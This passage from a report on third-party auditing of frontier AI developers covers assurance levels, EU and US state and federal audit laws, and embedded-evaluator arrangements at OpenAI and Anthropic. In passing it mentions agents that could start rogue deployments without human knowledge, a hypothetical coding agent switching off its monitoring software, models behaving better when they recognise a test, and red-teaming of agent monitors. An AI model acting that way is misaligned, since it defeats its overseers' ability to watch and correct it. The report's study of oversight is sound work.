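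Other work is harder to assign to a level. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Examining internal systems is typical of AAL-2, but having one person test some of them for three weeks is closer to AAL-1. METR also ran a pilot on the risk of losing control of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it. The pilot covered four companies but only one kind of risk, so it probably falls between the two levels. METR's October assessment of research speed at Anthropic may be the nearest to AAL-2 because METR had access to internal data, but it was also limited to one question.

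The most technically ambitious test was of a small model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage co-founded, evaluated it in August with unused prompts from an existing safety test suite. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. Both sides approved the code and used hardware attestation (a signed record, produced by the hardware, of what it is running) to confirm that the approved code was running. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights then went into a sealed computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, so Google could not prepare the model for the questions. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score.

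Hardware attestation is an AAL-4 method, but a test using one set of prompts on one small model supports only a very narrow conclusion. The test was still progress, because in January Brundage and colleagues knew of similar tests only on small models that no company was selling.

Their date for AAL-1 was right, since evaluators were already doing such work. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in protecting company secrets and standardising methods. No assessment published this year seems to meet the full description of AAL-2, which includes months of work, some continuous monitoring, interviews across the company and accredited evaluators. In September, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. That month the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a new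 body to accredit evaluators.

This does not prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast was about when an AAL-2 audit could be done, and a company may not have asked for one. A full AAL-3 audit in early 2027 looks unlikely. Embedded evaluators could be the start of the long engagement it requires, but someone other than the company must also pay the auditors, and under the pledges the White House announced on December 3, the companies hire their own. The AVERI pilot tested one of the many components of AAL-4.

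### How well the framework holds up

The levels are a proposal with almost no track record. Nobody has shown that an AAL-2 team finds more faults than an AAL-1 team. Researchers could test this by planting known faults and counting how many each team finds. No independent body assigns the levels. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, classed METR's 2025 review as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

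A single level also combines several things that can vary independently. The AVERI pilot had very strong protection against cheating but a very small scope, while an embedded team might see almost everything and still have to trust the company's logs. Auditors with full access but poor tests could also learn very little, a related objection summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. It would probably be clearer to report the scope, dates, methods and assumptions about honesty separately, next to the level.

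*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an essay by the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that professional assurance standards already exist and mainly lack the right content for AI. If so, the field may need detailed criteria more than new levels. The two systems also treat deception differently. The IAASB counts intentional misstatements and omissions as misstatements, so an auditor giving reasonable assurance can't ignore them. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so calling AAL-2 "reasonable assurance" seems generous.

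The rule that conclusions expire after a material change also has a gap, because nobody has agreed what counts as material. A company that chose its own definition would be deciding when its own audit expires. If every edit to a system prompt counted, a conclusion might not last a week, but if only a new model counted, a company could switch off a classifier and keep its certificate.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the levels as preliminary sketches and want an independent body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, to define them more rigorously. They also propose pilots at the higher levels and studies of whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. While the field works towards a common standard for material change, they would have each certificate list in advance which changes require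 a new review. Companies now hiring auditors could put such a list in their contracts before that standard exists.

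## What the law requires developers to document and have audited

A contract can give an auditor more than the law requires, but only if the company agrees to it. None of the main laws on frontier models requires records detailed enough for an outsider to trace the training. The European Union requires the fullest written account of how a company made its model, but it doesn't require an independent audit of it. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, mostly to check that the company follows its own published safety rules.

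### The European Union's technical file

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Article 53 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

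Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain at a minimum. The provider must describe the model's architecture, its training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also record where the data came from, how staff selected and filtered it, and how much computing power the training used. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For such a model, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods and results, and any adversarial testing, fine-tuning and alignment work.

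The duty to give reasons is unusual and could greatly help an auditor. If engineers added a reward for answering biology homework and it weakened the model's refusals, the auditor might find their reasons for adding it in the file. But the duty covers only "key" choices, and the provider is the first to judge which choices are key.

The public gets much less information. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, using a Commission template that covers the main datasets and, for scraped web pages, the 10% of domains that supplied the most content.

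The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it fill in a standard documentation form and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. For models with systemic risk, they also send the AI Office a model report that covers how they developed the model, what risks they found and why they decided to go ahead. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read what the model did instead of relying on a score. Officials can also ask for many more samples.

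The code also calls for independent external evaluators, with two large exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

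The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand the technical file and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep what they obtain confidential, so they could request a company's file without the public hearing about it. An appointed expert could come close to being an outside auditor of training, but the Act sets no schedule for appointing one.

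### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both impose their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments. They must report serious incidents to the state.

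The law determines which topics the framework covers, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would count as dangerous, but the company writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. Neither law requires a description of the reward signals or the order of the training runs. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets.

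The law firm Cooley points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance. Both depend on published statements, state enforcement and, in California, whistleblower protections.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois used the same basic design and added an audit requirement, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

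The audit duty applies to developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds, and the computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports could come out well after the start date.

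The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the company to publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. On a literal reading, the auditor should therefore also check whether the company's public risk claims are true.

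That could be the most demanding part of the audit. If a company states that it removed detailed pathogen research from its training data, an auditor could hardly confirm this without examining the data or the filter records. A cautious audit firm may interpret its task more narrowly and check only that the required documents exist and that staff followed them. Incident reporting is in a different section of the law, so the audit doesn't directly cover whether the company reported incidents on time.

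The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has an established body of such rules, but frontier AI does not yet, so the first auditors will have to choose or write their own. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Legislators clarified who could do the audits after John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that nothing would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

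The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. The access clause mentions materials but not staff or working systems, so an auditor who wants to interview the reinforcement learning team, or run the model with its classifier switched off, might have to negotiate that access. This is a serious weakness by Chiodo's standard, which puts access to people ahead of access to documents.

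Under the Act's conflict-of-interest rules, the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, though the Act's definitions don't explain what counts as one. The company may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The company also chooses the auditor, and the audit clause doesn't stop it from switching auditors after a bad report.

In the report, the auditor states whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used, and the kinds of information they reviewed. Unless these details are redacted, they should let readers distinguish a thorough audit from a quick look at some policies.

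The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act also allows redactions when officials request access to the report, which is a little odd because another section protects unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests.

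The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. It must also keep other information it redacted from its publications for five years. But the audit and framework provisions don't require it to keep training logs, dataset versions, reward code or checkpoints, unless it promised to do so in its own framework.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest developers, so the embarrassment of a published unfavorable audit may matter more to them than the fine.

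### Rules for the auditors

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California enacted two laws on AI auditors this year. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license verification organisations, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape the California and Illinois measures.

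California therefore regulates auditors, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois does require this, but it does not register auditors. If California's working groups finish before 2028, auditors in Illinois may adopt the results as the "best practices" they have to follow.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" after the White House announced its own plan for outside audits. The question is a good one, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict requirements for auditors.

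### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than Illinois law for the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill has two levels of outside checking.

The first applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with its own published framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, but the auditor would have a right to access "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials. The audit would be narrower, however, because it would check the company only against its framework, not against a wider set of legal duties.

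The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Each would also hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any material limits on its access. If it later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, for example because a model had gained a new capability, it would have seven days to report that.

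The bill counts risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone start a pandemic, which is far harder than checking that a company ran the tests it promised.

The licensing rules give verifiers reasons to be careful. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk reduction, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. But licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

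Very large developers and their verifiers would have to keep each unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and show them to the Commerce Department and the attorney general on request. None of the other American texts comes as close to requiring a record of the evidence, but "supporting materials" need not include a training log that nobody consulted. Developers who broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million.

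OpenAI supports parts of the bill. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam hoped for a committee session on the bill that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

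ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had warned that an earlier draft could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed similar language, it could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Illinois legislators had instead planned to let companies satisfy the state requirement by following a designated federal law with equivalent audits.

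### The White House accord

The six companies' pledge to hire auditors comes from an agreement that President Trump and company leaders signed on September 29. It is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to refer broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether to turn these steps into law later.

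Stan reports that each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timeline for its technical controls by December 31. The minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until January 31, so companies will choose their auditors before settling what the auditors should measure them against. This order could be useful if the auditors help improve the standards, but helping to write them would make the auditors less independent when judging the company by them.

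*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulation. The published commitments don't require developers to keep training records.

### Whether these duties would let an outsider trace the training

The table compares the main duties already in law with the stages of the pipeline. The EU column includes the voluntary code, and the duties in the last column apply from 2028.

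| Stage | EU technical file and code | California, New York and Illinois | What the Illinois auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Origin, selection and filtering, for officials; a public summary | A public summary of datasets, in California only | Only what the company's framework or public risk claims cover |
| Pretraining | Architecture, methods, key choices with reasons, computing power | The framework need not cover it | Only what the framework or public risk claims cover |
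| Post-training, including safety training | What the model is designed to optimise for; a description of fine-tuning and alignment | Risk reduction measures, as the company describes them | Whether the company applied those measures |
| Classifiers and system prompts | Safeguards, in the code's model report | Risk reduction measures, as the company describes them | Whether the company applied those measures |
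| Internal testing | Methods and results; the code adds random samples | Public summaries of risk assessments and results | Whether the promised assessments took place |
| Release or internal use | Reasons for going ahead, in the code's model report | The review process; regular summaries of internal risk for the state | Whether the company followed its process |

Most of these duties produce descriptions, and a company can describe its reinforcement learning accurately in two pages without keeping the reward code, the settings of each run or the intermediate checkpoints. To trace how a model was trained, an auditor needs those original records and a way to match them to the finished model. A compliance audit instead checks whether a company did what a rule or its own framework required.

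Suppose a company's coding agent starts switching off the software that monitors it, and investigators want to know which training run caused this. An EU official could read in the technical file that the company rewarded finished tasks and penalised rule-breaking, and could then ask for the logs. If the company had deleted them, the official would have only the description. An Illinois auditor might find that the company had promised in its framework to test for this behaviour before internal use, and that staff ran the test and the model passed. The auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance without explaining where the behaviour came from.

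Compliance audits can still catch important failures. If Anthropic's framework had promised continuous classifier coverage, an auditor could have found the eleven-month gap by comparing that promise with the deployment logs, without knowing how the company trained the classifier or the main model.

These audits work less well when the company has promised very little. One developer might commit to testing for bioweapons risk at every doubling of training compute, while another commits to "appropriate testing". If both test once a year, the first will probably fail its audit and the second will pass. Companies may therefore learn to write vaguer frameworks. California, New York and Illinois all require companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, which should slow that trend, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could challenge a weak framework.

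### What companies disclose now

Developers publish less about their models than EU officials can request. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models and how they build and release them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the drop is not entirely due to companies disclosing less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

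Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release. An auditor tracing a model would begin with the first two. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score does not prove that the company's statements are true. IBM's result suggests that a commercial developer can disclose much more than most do, but IBM's models are not at the frontier, where companies have more valuable secrets to protect.

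### The dispute over lighter rules

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad practices, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so California lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which officials can use to write better rules later. The report acknowledges that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

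There is a good practical case for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. A law from early 2023 that prescribed in detail how to document training might have covered little of reinforcement learning for agents. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing such standards into law. Lawmakers also want to spare smaller firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Franklin emphasises that the bill would cover only a handful of companies.

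Audits against a company's own framework also produce clearer answers, because whether the company ran a promised test is mostly a question of fact. TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that even the Illinois audit would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", CNHI reported. That complaint applies much more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who would have to weigh benefits against catastrophes.

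The lighter design is flawed because the company sets the standards it will later be audited against. The company also controls most of the evidence and has legal reasons to write less down. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. A company that follows such advice might reasonably hold its most candid discussions with its lawyers present, and an auditor may never see what was said.

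Legislators could fix part of this by requiring developers to keep the data versions, code, settings, evaluation results and main checkpoints behind each released model for a fixed period, in whatever format they already use. This would not dictate how developers train their models. Storing the records would cost money, and a large archive of checkpoints would be a tempting target for thieves. But if a company has already deleted its records, no later law or better-equipped auditor can recover them, so the case for a retention duty is stronger than the case for detailed training rules.

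## Agreeing access, independence and the right to publish

Until a law requires more, auditors see only what a company agrees to show them. The two sides settle this in a contract before work starts, and usually also agree who pays, who can remove material from the report and who can end the arrangement. A mistake in any of these terms can spoil an otherwise careful audit. For example, an auditor might read every training log and then need the company's permission to discuss them.

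### Why companies let evaluators in, and what they hold back

Outsiders used to do most of their tests on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss some of the worst risks, which can arise while only the company's staff are using a model. The risk also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring software covers every copy. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

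Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but it can't publish everything relevant. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators read this material and publish their conclusions. But the computing and training details are what an auditor most needs to trace how a company made a model, so the auditor and the company are likely to argue about them.

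Evaluators who hold secrets become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed METR's servers and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. In February, METR (2026) explained that it sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

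Companies reduce the risk further by having evaluators work on company premises and devices. This is sensible, but it may also let the company see which files an evaluator opens, which an auditor looking for deception would not want.

### The arrangements of 2025 and 2026

Evaluators now publish many of their terms, so outsiders can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the conditions of a pilot with four companies, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers the access that began in October. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. Most of the detail on those groups comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements Mowshowitz collected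 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In the table, a chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication | Length, exit and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 | Unredacted or internal versions of most reports, and other internal material; in the first review, also written answers and interviews with key staff | Varies. Anthropic could have vetoed one review in October 2026, but for another in November it could only redact | One report, or one section of a report, at a time |
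| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; private information on how it uses and monitors AI | Each company approved the release of its own private information; none could veto the public report | One month; a company could withdraw silently before approving its information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, for six METR staff with company equipment and workspace | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | Continuing and voluntary |
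| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Six staff for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay | The first phase covers only this run |
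| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire publishes findings as the work goes on | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

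Companies could withdraw silently from METR's pilot, which makes its results harder to interpret. The four companies that METR names all stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out, perhaps because it disliked its private report. Medical researchers have a similar problem when drug companies publish only the trials that went well.

METR disclosed other compromises too. It mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with these companies affected its decisions.

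In its public report, METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. None of the companies had the right to approve the report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier agreements.

### How close OpenAI's terms come to employee access

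In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made similar criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In her view, the evaluators' access is very narrow, only two of the groups seem really able to talk to staff, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

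Apollo's interview terms are unusually detailed. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that the team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. Checking the story this way protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings. But an engineer who knew that the story would go to management for confirmation might not mention it.

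OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may turn out to be a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public will read only about models already on the market. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The committee is outside management, but it belongs to the organisation that controls the company.

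Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI declined to show. This is almost no burden on the company and is very useful to readers. They can distinguish a refusal that probably doesn't matter, such as withholding one old spreadsheet, from one that would, such as withholding the reward code for the model in question.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work, since the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it has refused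 once.

### METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic shows how these terms work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. That is a little over half a year's work for one person, to assess a company with thousands of employees. They took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens (credit for running its models), mostly to analyse data.

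The team held about 15 interviews and saw a lot that outsiders normally don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

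METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR calculated the acceleration by dividing the index's monthly rise after October 2025 by its monthly rise from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

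The estimate depends a lot on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR said the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would probably mean 1.9 is too high, while the second would be a reason to trust 1.4 less.

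After considering all the evidence, including the private data, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help (1 + 0.2 × 1).

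Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it used that right to remove most of METR's best evidence. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

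Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check would have covered how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A company's right to end an arrangement can therefore matter even if the company cancels only part of the work, because a developer worried about one question could cancel that question and still receive a report on everything else.

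Bot Mutiny also describes a conflict of interest that METR disclosed. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosure and review are reasonable precautions, but evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of specialists, so such conflicts will keep arising.

### What readers can conclude from it

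A reader can reasonably conclude that a competent outside team saw detailed internal data and came to believe there was a large acceleration. The team doesn't seem to have expected this at the start. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Since people tend to find what they expect, his earlier forecast makes the result slightly more credible.

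Readers can't check whether the team was right. The published analyses are consistent with almost no acceleration or with nearly a threefold one, so the confidence in "about twice" comes partly from evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

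The result is also easy to overinterpret. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far benchmark scores reflect more general abilities. The assessment also doesn't show whether Anthropic uses enough of its computing power for safety, because the company dropped the relevant check.

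### The public and private versions of the August report

During the same project, METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report for August with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly be above two.

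METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it made the company sound surer than it was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. An auditor who only checked whether each public statement was true would probably have passed this one. To catch and report the problem, an auditor needs to see both versions and have the right to describe how they differ.

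On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but the filing does not prove that it did.

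### The argument that METR can't check Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Under accounting rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges thinks many METR employees would have to do the same under those rules, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

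The essay also questions METR's finances. METR accepts free tokens, which are the main thing AI companies sell. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

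METR also has few staff for the size of the job. Gyges cites about 35 METR employees, only some of whom evaluate models, against thousands at Anthropic. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Even if all of them moved into Anthropic's offices, they could follow only a small part of what happens there, and METR works with other companies too.

Finally, Gyges points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank, by contrast, can't ask its regulator to leave after a critical report. METR's staff know that Anthropic can do this, and METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

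METR's published rules address some of these objections. METR accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it discloses in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate and should be financially and operationally independent of it. The company can't veto what the embedded METR team publishes. Neither organisation's rules fully address friendships or the company's power to end access.

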